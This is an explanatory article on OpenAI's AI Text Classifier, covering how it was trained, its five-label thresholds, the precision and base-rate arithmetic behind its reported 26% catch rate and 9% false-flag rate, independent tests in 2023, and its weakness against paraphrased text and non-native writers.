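# OpenAI's AI Text Classifier: its reported accuracy and its withdrawal in July 2023

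## What the classifier was and how it worked

The AI Text Classifier was a free web tool from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Users pasted in a passage of English, and the tool rated how likely it was that an AI system had written it. When OpenAI launched the classifier on 31 January 2023, it announced that the tool had caught 26% of the AI-written texts in a test set and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. OpenAI took it down on 20 July 2023, citing its "low rate of accuracy".

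ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes essays and answers homework questions on request, had come out two months earlier, on 30 November 2022. It is built on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. O'Brien and Gecker (2023), in *ChatGPT just created a new tool to catch students trying to cheat*, reported for the Associated Press that New York City, Los Angeles and other large school districts had begun to block it by the time classes resumed in January, and that the French university Sciences Po had prohibited it. Klein (2023), in *Can Digital Tools Detect ChatGPT-Inspired Cheating?*, reported on a survey by the non-profit Quill.org of more than 750 educators who use its online literacy platform. Over 80% said they were concerned about students using ChatGPT for their assignments, and 17% said they had already seen students try to pass off its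 work as their own. The respondents all used a single platform, and the 17% figure depends on teachers' own judgement of who had cheated, but there was clearly demand for a detector.

Some teachers were still using an older detector, OpenAI's GPT-2 Output Detector from 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI released the versions of GPT-2, an early language model, from smallest to largest to allow time to study the risks before each release. The detector came out alongside the largest version. OpenAI built it by further training RoBERTa, an existing language model suited to analysing text, to distinguish GPT-2's output from the web pages GPT-2 had been trained on. In a test on 5,000 passages of each kind, it recognised GPT-2's text with about 95% accuracy. OpenAI thought this too low for the detector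 to be used on its own, and noted that the output of larger models was harder to classify.

ChatGPT's model was larger and newer than GPT-2. *RoBERTa Base OpenAI Detector*, the tool's documentation page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, strongly advises against using it on suspected ChatGPT text to accuse students of misconduct. People still used it that way. In early January 2023, Michigan Public (2023) reported on a philosophy professor in South Carolina who said he had caught a student with it. Quill.org and a partner organisation built a teacher-friendly version, which they claimed was roughly 80 to 90% accurate.

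### How OpenAI trained it

The new classifier was meant to recognise text from many language models, including recent ones. OpenAI's launch announcement, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), describes the method in a short paragraph.

OpenAI began by collecting texts that it believed people had written. The Decoder's news report, *OpenAI releases AI text detector for ChatGPT and other models*, lists three sources, including a Wikipedia dataset and WebText, a collection of web pages that OpenAI first assembled to train GPT-2. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that they built the original WebText from pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. They kept only pages whose links had earned at least three "karma", Reddit's points for approval, which left about eight million documents. The Decoder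 dates the WebText collection used for the classifier to 2019, well before ChatGPT, so it is fairly safe to assume that people wrote nearly all of it.

The remaining source was a set of answers that people had written to train InstructGPT, an OpenAI model designed to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write the responses a good model should give. They answered prompts that customers had submitted to OpenAI's system, along with some that the contractors had made up. The InstructGPT training set held about 13,000 of these prompts, mostly in English.

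Next, OpenAI divided every text into a prompt and a response. The InstructGPT material was already divided this way. For example, one illustrative prompt in the InstructGPT paper asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and makes friends with a seal, and a contractor's story would be the response. An encyclopedia article isn't written in response to a request, so OpenAI had to split it, presumably by treating the opening as the prompt and the rest as the response.

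OpenAI then gave the same prompts to a range of language models, some its own and some from other organisations, and paired each response with the human text on the same topic. For the bear and the seal, there would be a human story and one or more machine stories.

This trouble arises because a model in training will pick up any difference that separates the two sets of examples, whether or not it has to do with authorship. If the human examples were articles on medieval history and the AI examples were cover letters, a classifier could get a perfect score by checking for kings and castles, but it would fail when given a ChatGPT essay on medieval history. Matching the topics removes that shortcut but not all others. *LLMTrace* (2025), a later dataset for training detectors, also pairs each AI text with a human one by theme, but it matches the spread of text lengths as well, so that a detector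 cannot simply learn that one side writes longer. OpenAI's announcement mentions pairing by topic but does not mention length.

OpenAI fine-tuned a language model on these pairs, meaning that it took a model that had already learned the general patterns of language and trained it further on a narrower task. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) describes the usual method for building detectors. Developers attach a small classification module to an existing model, give it texts labelled as human or AI, and adjust the whole model until its outputs fit the labels. The GPT-2 Output Detector was also built this way. For the classifier, OpenAI started with one of its own GPT models, the family that includes ChatGPT, according to the company as quoted in Search Engine Land's *OpenAI launches new tool to detect AI-generated text*.

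The classifier had no written rules for identifying AI prose, and nobody could extract any from the finished model. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, told O'Brien and Gecker, "We don't fundamentally know what kind of pattern it pays attention to." Anyone who had to act on the classifier's conclusion, such as a teacher, therefore could not check the evidence behind it, whereas a plagiarism checker can show the passage a student copied.

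The choice of human texts also limited the classifier. The encyclopedia articles, web pages that Reddit users liked and answers by hired contractors were varied, but they were mostly written by adults in English and were very different from, for example, a fourteen-year-old's book report. OpenAI acknowledged that these texts might not represent all kinds of human writing.

### How to measure a detector

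A model like this gives each text a score, here between 0 and 1, with higher scores for texts that look more like the AI-written examples. To turn scores into labels, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which a text gets a certain label. Security gates at a shop door also use a threshold, beeping when the signal from an anti-theft tag is strong enough.

Suppose 1,000 customers leave a shop and 50 of them are thieves. The anti-theft gate beeps at 40 of the thieves. It also beeps at 57 of the 950 honest customers, perhaps because a cashier forgot to deactivate a tag. The true positive rate is the share of thieves who set off the gate, 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of honest customers who set it off, 57 out of 950, or 6%. For a text detector, the true positive rate is the share of AI-written texts it flags as AI-written, and the false positive rate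 is the share of human-written texts it flags as AI-written.

The guard at the door needs to know the precision, which is the probability that a customer who sets off the gate is a thief. The gate beeped 97 times, 40 of them for thieves, so the precision is about 41%, and most of the people the guard stops have done nothing wrong.

The manager can raise the threshold so that only stronger signals count. Perhaps the gate now catches 25 thieves and wrongly flags 19 honest customers. The false positive rate has dropped to 2% and the precision has risen to 57%, but half the thieves get through undetected. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a better gate reduces both.

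Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all customers who are stealing, which is 5% here. In a town where only 5 customers in 1,000 steal, the original gate, unchanged, would catch 4 of the 5 thieves and beep at about 60 honest people, so its precision would fall to roughly 6%.

The same arithmetic explains why OpenAI was dissatisfied with 95% accuracy in 2019. Half the passages in that test were AI-written, a much higher share than one would expect in homework. If 100 of 2,000 essays are AI-written and the detector errs equally often on both kinds, it flags 95 of the AI essays and 95 of the 1,900 human ones, so an accusation based on a flag would be wrong half the time. Earlier in 2019, OpenAI had written that a detector in real use would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. At 99.9%, the detector would flag about 100 of these essays correctly and 2 falsely.

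### What a user saw

To use the classifier, a visitor logged in to a web page with an OpenAI account, pasted in a text and pressed a button. The text had to be at least 1,000 characters, roughly 150 to 250 words, because OpenAI had found the classifier very unreliable on anything shorter.

The answer came as a single sentence, which *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (2023) records in its five versions. It began "The classifier considers the text to be" and ended with one of five labels. The user did not see the score, but The Decoder reported the thresholds that OpenAI had set:

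| Label | Score behind it |
|---|---|
| Very unlikely AI-generated | below 0.1 |
| Unlikely AI-generated | 0.1 to 0.45 |
| Unclear if it is AI-generated | 0.45 to 0.9 |
| Possibly AI-generated | 0.9 to 0.98 |
| Likely AI-generated | above 0.98 |

OpenAI deliberately made the score bands uneven. The classifier labelled a text with a score of 0.89 "unclear" and used "likely" only for scores above 0.98. OpenAI explained that it had adjusted the threshold to keep false positives low and would mark a text as likely AI-written only if the classifier was very confident. It therefore let many AI-written texts go undetected in order to wrongly flag fewer human-written ones.

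The classifier's scores did not reflect how common AI writing was in a particular classroom. It had been trained on pairs of human-written and AI-written text, so something like half or more of its training examples were AI-written. A user who had seen a score of 0.89 might well have mistaken it for an 89% chance of cheating. OpenAI also warned that the classifier was sometimes extremely confident and wrong on texts very different from its training data. The high threshold did not protect against those errors, because a confidently wrong score could still exceed it.

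A participant in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text!*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, quoted the company as saying that the page gave classes rather than estimated probabilities and that it did not plan to release the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. OpenAI had released the weights of its GPT-2 Output Detector in 2019, while conceding that this helped people who wanted to evade the detector. Withholding the new classifier's weights in 2023 made evasion harder, but OpenAI admitted that it was still possible, because anyone could keep rewording a passage and resubmitting it until the label changed.

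### What OpenAI wanted from it

OpenAI held that reliably detecting all AI-written text is impossible, but argued that a good classifier could still help counter false claims that a person had written something. Its examples were automated misinformation campaigns, academic dishonesty, and chatbots that pose as humans. According to the tool's page, as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Releases Tool To Detect AI-Written Content*, the classifier was intended "to foster conversation" about the distinction between human and AI writing, and its result should never be the sole evidence in a decision.

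OpenAI said it released the classifier to get feedback on whether imperfect tools like this one are useful, and it put out a form for teachers, parents and students along with a preliminary guide to ChatGPT for educators. It left policy decisions to schools. "We don't really push them one way or another," Lama Ahmad, a policy researcher at the company, told O'Brien and Gecker.

In the same article, Devin Page, a technology specialist for a school district in Maryland, expected districts to lift their blocks on ChatGPT, especially once OpenAI's detection service was in place. Schools would then have used the classifier to enforce their rules, not just to start a conversation, and OpenAI had not tested it for that purpose. According to The Decoder, the company had yet to evaluate it on student essays, automated disinformation campaigns or chat transcripts, which correspond to the three uses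 in its announcement.

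## OpenAI's own test: 26% caught, 9% falsely flagged

The two figures that OpenAI published at launch both come from its challenge set, a collection of English texts meant to be harder than the material the classifier had trained on. Both also count only the top label, "likely AI-generated", which required a score above 0.98. OpenAI left the other four labels out of its announcement, but The Decoder reported how often each one came up:

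| Label | Score | Share of human-written texts | Share of AI-written texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely AI-generated | below 0.1 | 5% | 2% |
| Unlikely AI-generated | 0.1 to 0.45 | 15% | 10% |
| Unclear if it is AI-generated | 0.45 to 0.9 | 50% | 34% |
| Possibly AI-generated | 0.9 to 0.98 | 21% | 28% |
| Likely AI-generated | above 0.98 | 9% | 26% |

The most common result for both kinds of text was "unclear". Half of the human texts got that label, and only 20% got one of the two labels that pointed to a human author. *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* found something similar in an outside test, where the classifier labeled 45.3% of human-written computer science abstracts "unclear".

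A teacher might reasonably have treated "possibly" as a flag too. The classifier would then have caught 54% of the AI texts but falsely flagged 30% of the human ones. Any error rate for this tool depends partly on how the tester counted the middle labels, and outside testers counted them differently. *Perception, performance, and detectability of conversational artificial intelligence across 32 university courses*, which tested the classifier on real student work, counted both "possibly" and "likely" as flags and "unclear" as a verdict of human. *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* counted "unclear" as a wrong answer for both human and AI texts. By that rule, the classifier would have correctly classified only 20% of the human texts in OpenAI's own test.

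The wording of the labels was also a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. The classifier assigned "likely" 2.9 times as often to AI texts as to human ones, but "possibly" only 1.3 times as often, which makes "possibly" very weak evidence of AI writing. It assigned "unclear" and "unlikely" each about two-thirds as often to AI texts as to human ones, so an essay marked "unclear" was about as likely to be human as one marked "unlikely".

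### Familiar and unfamiliar text

OpenAI also measured the classifier in a way that does not depend on a threshold. Pick one AI text and one human text at random and compare their scores. The AUC is the chance that the AI text has the higher score, so a detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. (The letters stand for "area under the curve". The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area beneath it equals this chance.)

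| Detector | AUC on the validation set | AUC on the challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 Output Detector | 0.95 | 0.43 |

These figures, also from The Decoder, are consistent with the five-label table. The classifier labeled 26% of the AI texts "likely" and gave 91% of the human texts a lower label, so this combination occurs in about 24% of random pairs of one AI text and one human text. Across all label combinations, the AI text gets the higher label in 50.6% of pairs, the two texts tie in 26.8%, and the human text gets the higher label in 22.6%. Adding half the ties to the 50.6% gives an AUC of 0.64. The reported 0.66 is slightly higher, presumably because the exact scores could still separate some texts that shared a label.

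The validation set held texts of the same kind as the training texts, and there the classifier rated the human text as more likely to be AI-written than the AI text in only 3 pairs out of 100. On the challenge set it did so in 34. Much of what it had learned evidently did not carry over to other writing, which OpenAI had warned at launch could happen, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases tool to detect machine-written text* (2023). The 0.97 on the validation set therefore overstates how well the classifier worked on other kinds of text.

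Choosing a better threshold would not have repaired OpenAI's classifier, because its AUC had dropped, meaning that human and AI texts were mixed together across the whole range of scores. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) describes a detector that a new threshold would help, built on the same RoBERTa model as the GPT-2 Output Detector. It still separated human from AI text very well on unfamiliar material, but its scores had shifted, so the default threshold of 0.5 produced bad labels. Moving the threshold would fix most of these errors.

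An AUC of 0.66 is low. GPTZero, a commercial detector, later scored 0.96 even on short passages, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. That test used different texts, so the two scores are only roughly comparable.

The GPT-2 Output Detector's 0.43 is worse than guessing. In 57 out of 100 pairs, it rated the human text as more likely to be AI-written than the AI text. The new classifier, too, had more trouble with text from larger models, as OpenAI had predicted in 2019. These numbers are consistent with OpenAI's claim that the classifier was "significantly more reliable" than its predecessor on text from recent systems, but the predecessor was a very low standard for comparison.

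### What a flag was worth

Suppose a teacher runs 1,000 essays through the classifier, 100 of them AI-written, and acts only on the label "likely". If the classifier performs as it did on the challenge set, it flags 26 of the AI essays and 81 of the 900 human ones. The precision is 26 out of 107, or 24%, so about three in four of the flagged students wrote their own work. If the teacher also acts on "possibly", the classifier catches 54 AI essays but flags 270 human ones, and the precision falls to 17%. If 500 of the 1,000 essays are AI-written, "likely" alone flags 130 AI essays and 45 human ones, for a precision of 74%.

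Tarran (2023), in *OpenAI’s text classifier won’t calm fears about AI-written homework*, did this calculation for a Royal Statistical Society website, using three base rates from surveys of students. In a poll by *The Stanford Daily*, 17% of respondents had used ChatGPT for final assignments or exams, but only about 5% had handed in its text with little or no editing. In a survey by Intelligent.com, 30% of college students had used ChatGPT for written homework. The table below shows these three cases and the two above, counting only "likely" as a flag. It also compares the classifier's accuracy, the share of all essays it gets right, with the accuracy of calling every essay human.

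| AI-written essays per 1,000 | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of calling every essay human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 | 86 | 13% | 87.8% | 95% |
| 100 | 26 | 81 | 24% | 84.5% | 90% |
| 170 | 44 | 75 | 37% | 80.0% | 83% |
| 300 | 78 | 63 | 55% | 71.5% | 70% |
| 500 | 130 | 45 | 74% | 58.5% | 50% |

The 5% row is probably the closest of Tarran's three to what OpenAI tested. The higher survey figures include students who used ChatGPT for ideas or heavily rewrote its output, and the classifier's 26% catch rate may not hold for their essays.

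Tarran also calculated how many essays would have to be AI-written for a flag to prove cheating "beyond reasonable doubt", which judges in surveys have put at between 80% and 99% certainty. For a flag to be right 80% of the time, at least 58% of the essays would have to be AI-written, and for 90%, at least 76%. The statistician Robert Matthews objected to using a group's base rate against an individual at all, comparing it to convicting someone for living in an area known for gangs. In his view, the teacher should start from the chance that this particular student would use ChatGPT for this particular assignment. Even then, a flag could raise the probability to 80% only if the teacher already thought the student had more likely than not cheated.

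The 26% in the table is the true positive rate, which covers only AI-written texts. On an even split of human and AI texts, the classifier would be right about 91% of the human texts and 26% of the AI texts, for an accuracy of 58.5%. A common description of the classifier confuses the two measures. For example, a tweet by the journalist Sam Biddle, which the AI Incident Database lists among its reports on the tool, called it "accurate 26% of the time". A detector that answered a yes-or-no question correctly only 26% of the time would be quite useful, since a user could reverse every answer and be right 74% of the time.

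Accuracy is a flattering measure here, though. At a base rate of 10% the classifier scores a respectable-sounding 84.5%, and a teacher who never suspects anyone scores 90%. The classifier beats that teacher only when more than about 26% of the essays are AI-written. (That this is also the true positive rate is a coincidence.)

### The limits OpenAI listed

OpenAI published a list of six limitations with the classifier. It gave reasons for some of them and left others unexplained.

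The 1,000-character minimum excluded the worst cases, but OpenAI warned that the classifier sometimes mislabelled longer texts too. Length probably matters because a short text holds little evidence. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time is hard to tell from a fair one after ten tosses but easy after a thousand. Similarly, if a model uses certain words or sentence patterns only slightly more often than people do, the difference is hard to detect in a short text, including one just over the limit.

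OpenAI recommended the classifier only for English because it performed significantly worse in other languages. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI attributed this to training texts written mostly by adults in English, and warned of errors on children's writing for the same reason. The warning mattered for schools that wanted the tool, because many of their students were children.

The classifier also did poorly on computer code, and OpenAI did not explain why. One reason may be a lack of suitable training examples. Code also leaves a writer less freedom than prose does, so two competent programmers who write a short function to sort a list may well produce nearly the same lines, and a language model may too.

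The classifier also could not reliably tell whether a person or an AI wrote highly predictable text. OpenAI's example was a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is identical whoever writes it. Unlike the limits on short texts and other languages, this one would remain even with perfect training data, because the text contains no trace of its author. Few school assignments are this predictable, but a definition of photosynthesis or a standard account of a lab procedure comes fairly close.

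Evading the classifier took little editing. When Search Engine Journal's reporter accepted minor edits from the writing assistant Grammarly, the label on a ChatGPT essay dropped from "possibly" to "unclear". OpenAI said that developers can retrain a classifier on the tricks that have fooled it, but that it was unclear whether detection has a long-term advantage. Evaders can test their edits against each retrained version.

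The two remaining items on the list concern confident mistakes. OpenAI linked these to a known weakness of classifiers built on neural networks, which are "poorly calibrated" outside their training data. A detector is well calibrated if users can read its scores as probabilities, so that about 90% of the texts scoring 0.9 are AI-written. In the challenge set, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, at least 98% of the texts scoring above 0.98 should have been AI-written, but only 26 of 35 (74%) were. Fewer than 10% of the texts scoring below 0.1 should have been AI-written, but 2 of 7 (29%) were.

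A different mix of texts would not make the scores accurate. The top label would be right 98% of the time only if about 94% of all the texts were AI-written, but then about 87% of the texts labelled "very unlikely" would be AI-written too. The classifier was overconfident in both directions. Its high threshold reduced false accusations, but not to anywhere near the 2% that a score of 0.98 might suggest.

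### What OpenAI did not test or publish

Besides student essays, disinformation and chat transcripts, OpenAI's testing had a gap for text that people and AI had written together. Tangermann, in *We Tested OpenAI's New AI-Detector and Uhhhhh*, quotes the tool's page as saying that the company had "not thoroughly assessed" the classifier on such text. The Decoder thought this was probably one of the most common ways people used AI for writing. If a student drafts an essay and ChatGPT smooths the sentences, or ChatGPT drafts it and the student rewrites half, neither "human" nor "AI" is correct, and a school's rules may allow one of these uses and forbid the other. The classifier had no label for a mixture, and its training pairs contained only texts that OpenAI took to be wholly human or wholly machine-written.

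In its announcement, OpenAI said only that the texts in the challenge set were in English. It did not say how many there were, who or what wrote them, how long they were or how it selected them. According to Tangermann's quotations, the human-written text that OpenAI used for training and evaluation came mainly "from the public web".

The size matters because a small test gives imprecise figures. If the set held 100 human texts, 9 false flags would be compatible with an actual false positive rate anywhere from about 5% to 16%. With 10,000 human texts, the range would shrink to between 8.4% and 9.6%. At a school with 900 honest students, the wider range would mean anywhere from about 45 to 144 false flags.

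The test set's contents matter more than its size, and a larger sample would not solve the problem of not knowing what was in it. If OpenAI chose unusually difficult texts, 9% could overstate how often the classifier would wrongly flag an ordinary adult's article. The company's own warnings suggest that 9% could understate the rate for essays by children or people still learning English. OpenAI's announcement gives no separate false positive rate for either group.

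## What independent tests in 2023 found

Several groups of researchers tested the classifier on their own texts during the roughly six months it was online. Most of the samples were small, partly because OpenAI offered no way to run the classifier automatically, so testers had to paste in each text by hand. The results apply only to this classifier, and nobody can repeat the tests now that it is offline.

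In *To ChatGPT, or not to ChatGPT*, Pegoraro, Kumari and colleagues (2023) got the result closest to OpenAI's own. They began with 131,512 answers to questions about medicine, finance and general topics, 58,546 from people and the rest from ChatGPT. They kept about a tenth, choosing cases where the human and ChatGPT answers were either most or least alike. The classifier caught 31.9% of the ChatGPT answers and wrongly flagged 8.2% of the human ones, compared with the 26% and 9% OpenAI had reported.

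Pegoraro and colleagues do not explain how they turned the five labels into a yes or no. They probably counted only "likely" as a flag, since also counting "possibly" would have raised OpenAI's own figures to 54% and 30%. They also do not say how many answers reached the 1,000-character minimum. The classifier's catch rate was not unusually low for the time. Of the 20 detectors they tested, six caught more, and the best caught 47.3%.

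### How scoring changed the verdict

The choice of scoring rule greatly affected the results in *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content*. The study used 300 pairs of abstracts, one written by a human and one by ChatGPT, in each of three fields: computer science, physics, and the humanities and social sciences. In the simplest version of the test, ChatGPT wrote the whole abstract from only a paper's title.

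The classifier labelled 11% of the human-written computer science abstracts "very unlikely", 40% "unlikely", 45.3% "unclear", 3.7% "possibly" and none "likely". If "unclear" is counted as wrong, its accuracy on these abstracts was 51%, close to chance. But a teacher who acted only on "possibly" and "likely" would have wrongly suspected fewer than 4% of the authors. The table shows the same labels under three scoring rules.

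| Scoring rule | Human abstracts right | ChatGPT abstracts right |
|---|---|---|
| "Unclear" is always wrong | 51.0% | 80.7% |
| "Unclear" means human | 96.3% | 80.7% |
| Only "likely" is a flag, and all other labels mean human | 100% | 30.7% |

The classifier labelled 70% of the ChatGPT abstracts in physics and 63% of those in the humanities and social sciences "possibly" or "likely" AI-generated. It labelled 19.3% and 12%, respectively, "likely" AI-generated.

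Applied to the label shares, the same pairwise comparison that works for OpenAI's table gives an estimated AUC of about 0.94 or 0.95 in all three fields. That is close to the 0.97 OpenAI measured on familiar text and far above the 0.66 on its challenge set. The classifier was therefore good at ranking ChatGPT's abstracts above human ones, but most ChatGPT abstracts scored too low for the top label.

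Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023), in *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*, used a stricter rule. Nine researchers prepared 54 documents, six each:

- one text in English, about 10,000 characters long and at undergraduate level
- one text in another language, such as Latvian or Spanish, which they ran through a machine translator
- two unedited ChatGPT texts
- one ChatGPT text that they edited by hand
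- one ChatGPT text that they ran through the paraphrasing tool QuillBot

None of the human-written texts had ever been online, so no language model could have trained on them. The team ran the tests in March 2023 and had to work around the classifier, which often failed in the European late afternoon and early evening, presumably because of heavy use in the United States.

In the main count, a detector got credit only for the most confident correct answer, which for the classifier meant "likely" for AI texts and "very unlikely" for human ones. The classifier got 29 of the 54 texts right, or 54%. If "possibly" also counts as AI and every lower label as human, it got 38 right, or 70%.

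Orenstrakh, Karnalim and colleagues tested the classifier in April 2023 for their paper *Detecting LLM-Generated Text in Computing Education* (2023). They used 114 English texts that computing students had submitted between 2016 and 2018, nearly all of them reports for a databases course, and 20 texts that ChatGPT wrote for the same assignments. They cut longer texts to 2,500 characters and counted "unclear" results as wrong. The classifier correctly identified 108 of the human texts (95%) and 12 of the ChatGPT texts (60%).

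The study lists the six other human texts as false positives, but the classifier did not flag all of them as AI-written. Orenstrakh and colleagues gave each label a value, from 0% AI for "very unlikely" through 50% for "unclear" to 100% for "likely", and published the average for the human texts. Only a few combinations of labels produce that average, and all of them include at least two "unclear" texts among the six. The classifier therefore flagged the work of at most four of the 114 students.

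### False flags on human writing

The next table compares three of these tests with OpenAI's own, counting both "possibly" and "likely" as flags. It leaves out edited texts and the test by Pegoraro and colleagues, whose rule for counting flags is unknown.

| Test | Human texts flagged | AI texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's challenge set | 30% | 54% |
| *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content*, whole abstracts | 2% to 4% | 63% to 81% |
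| Weber-Wulff and colleagues | 0 of 18 | 13 of 18 (72%) |
| Orenstrakh and colleagues | at most 4 of 114 (3.5%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |

Weber-Wulff and colleagues' test produced no false flags on 18 human texts, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. A classifier that wrongly flagged 9% of human texts would still flag none of the 18 about 18% of the time. However, 9% is OpenAI's rate for "likely" alone, and Weber-Wulff and colleagues also counted "possibly" as an accusation. At OpenAI's 30% rate for the two labels together, the classifier would flag none of the 18 only about once in 600 tries.

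In OpenAI's test, the classifier rated only 5% of human texts "very unlikely" to be AI-generated, its strongest label for human writing. It gave that label to 17 of 18 human texts in Weber-Wulff and colleagues' test and to at least 103 of 114 in the coursework study. The gap is too wide to be due to chance, so the human texts in OpenAI's challenge set must have been much harder for the classifier than those in the other two studies.

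One likely reason is that the outside testers mostly used formal English prose by adults, which resembles much of the classifier's training data. Length may also have helped, since the human texts in Weber-Wulff and colleagues' test were about ten times the minimum length. The AI texts in the outside tests also all came from ChatGPT, whereas OpenAI trained the classifier on text from 34 models and may have used many of them for the challenge set.

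If a teacher checked 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, and the classifier did as well as it had on the computer science abstracts, acting on "possibly" and "likely" ratings would catch about 81 of the AI essays and wrongly cast suspicion on 33 students, for a precision of 71%. Using OpenAI's figures, the precision would be 17%. The 71% figure applies only if the students write like published computer scientists and those who use ChatGPT hand in its text unedited.

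### Editing and paraphrasing

Students who cheat have a reason to alter ChatGPT's text first, and the classifier performed poorly on altered text. Weber-Wulff and colleagues edited nine ChatGPT texts by hand, substituting synonyms and reordering parts of sentences. The classifier flagged five of them, compared with 13 of the 18 unedited ones, though with so few texts the difference could easily be due to chance. It flagged only two of the nine texts paraphrased by QuillBot, a drop that is harder to attribute to chance. In all, it missed 16 of the 36 ChatGPT texts, including 11 that had been edited or paraphrased.

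Orenstrakh and colleagues found much the same when they paraphrased ten of their ChatGPT texts with QuillBot. The classifier recognised six before paraphrasing and two afterwards. QuillBot takes a few seconds to use, so this was a much easier way to evade the classifier than repeatedly resubmitting a passage until the label changed.

In one task in *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content*, ChatGPT received the first half of a human-written abstract and wrote the second half, and the researchers gave the classifier only that second half. The classifier flagged 64% of these in computer science but only 24% in physics and 27% in the humanities and social sciences. The researchers noticed that it was very sensitive to length and more often gave a wrong or "unclear" result on shorter texts, so halving the abstracts probably lowered these rates.

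In another task, ChatGPT rewrote complete human abstracts to improve them. The classifier flagged 4% to 6% of the rewritten abstracts and labelled more than half of them "unclear" in every field. These results would suit a teacher who allows editing with ChatGPT but would be almost useless to one who forbids it.

The classifier's results on unedited text could also be erratic. Weber-Wulff and colleagues generated their 18 unedited ChatGPT texts in two batches of nine, using the same method but different prompts. The classifier labelled two texts "likely" in the first batch and seven in the second. Suspecting a mistake, the researchers checked their records and uploaded some documents again. They got different values and concluded that the tools themselves were inconsistent, though they did not study this systematically.

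### Whether the older detector was better

In two of the outside tests, OpenAI's GPT-2 Output Detector from 2019 was more accurate than the classifier, which OpenAI had presented as a clear improvement on it. The older tool got 39 of Weber-Wulff and colleagues' 54 documents right, and the classifier got 29. In the coursework study, the older tool was right about 112 of the 114 human texts and 19 of the 20 from ChatGPT, while the classifier was right about 108 and 12.

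Differences in scoring explain most of the first gap. The GPT-2 Output Detector reports a percentage, and Weber-Wulff and colleagues gave it full credit for an AI text at 80% or above. The classifier got full credit only for its "likely" label, which required a score over 0.98. If both tools get credit for flagging an AI text at any level and for not flagging a human text, the GPT-2 detector scores 40 and the classifier 38. The GPT-2 detector also wrongly flagged two human texts, both machine translations, while the classifier flagged none.

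The coursework result is harder to dismiss because the older GPT-2 Output Detector caught seven more of the same 20 ChatGPT texts, while the two tools did about equally well on the human texts if "unclear" isn't counted as an accusation. Different thresholds probably explain some of the gap. Orenstrakh and colleagues counted any GPT-2 Output Detector score above 50% as a flag, while OpenAI's classifier labelled a text "possibly" AI-generated only above 0.9. At least 103 of the human texts scored below 0.1 on the classifier, so OpenAI could have set a much lower threshold for this kind of writing without accusing many more students.

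The other two studies used far more texts, and both favour the newer classifier by a wide margin. Pegoraro and colleagues report that OpenAI's 2019 detector caught 7.2% of ChatGPT answers, less than a quarter of the classifier's rate, though it wrongly flagged fewer human answers (3.6%). *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* reports an F1 score of between 0.07 and 0.11 for the 2019 detector on abstracts that ChatGPT wrote in full. F1 combines precision and the true positive rate. If the test contained equal numbers of human and AI abstracts, the detector caught at most about 12% of the AI ones.

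The evidence that the older detector suited coursework and the newer one suited abstracts and short answers is mixed. Weber-Wulff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the older tool, the GPT-2 Output Detector, gave 33 of 50 ChatGPT-written scientific abstracts a high probability of being AI-written. The testers also may not all have used the same version of that detector, since OpenAI built a smaller and a larger one in 2019. *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* used the smaller, and Orenstrakh and colleagues describe the web version they tested as the larger. ChatGPT itself also changed during these months. On balance, the evidence supports OpenAI's claim for some kinds of text, but the free 2019 detector may well have served a teacher better on ordinary coursework.

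### Learners of English, other languages and code

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford study, tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays but only about 5% of the American ones. People often cite the study as proof that OpenAI's classifier discriminated against non-native writers, but these figures are averages across all seven detectors.

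The study lists one of the seven tools only as "OpenAI". The web address beside it belongs to the GPT-2 Output Detector, although the classifier was already online when the researchers ran their tests in March 2023. The 61% is also an average over all seven tools, six of them from other companies, so it does not directly measure the classifier's performance.

Liang and colleagues found that the essays flagged by all seven detectors had unusually low perplexity, meaning that a language model could easily predict their words. People with a limited vocabulary tend to write predictably, and so does ChatGPT. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the word choice in the TOEFL essays, the average false positive rate fell to 12%. These results give some indirect reason to suspect that OpenAI's classifier had the same weakness, but none of the tests above tried it on essays by learners. Weber-Wulff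 and colleagues' nine translated texts do not test this either, because a machine chose the English words.

Only one small test covered writing in a language other than English. Orenstrakh and colleagues submitted ten Spanish texts by students at a South American university and ten by ChatGPT. The classifier labelled all ten ChatGPT texts "likely" AI-generated, but it cleared none of the student texts, and the published average implies that it flagged at least six of them as "possibly" or "likely" AI-generated. Most of the other detectors made the opposite mistake and classified nearly all the Spanish texts as human. OpenAI had recommended the classifier only for English, and this result supports that advice.

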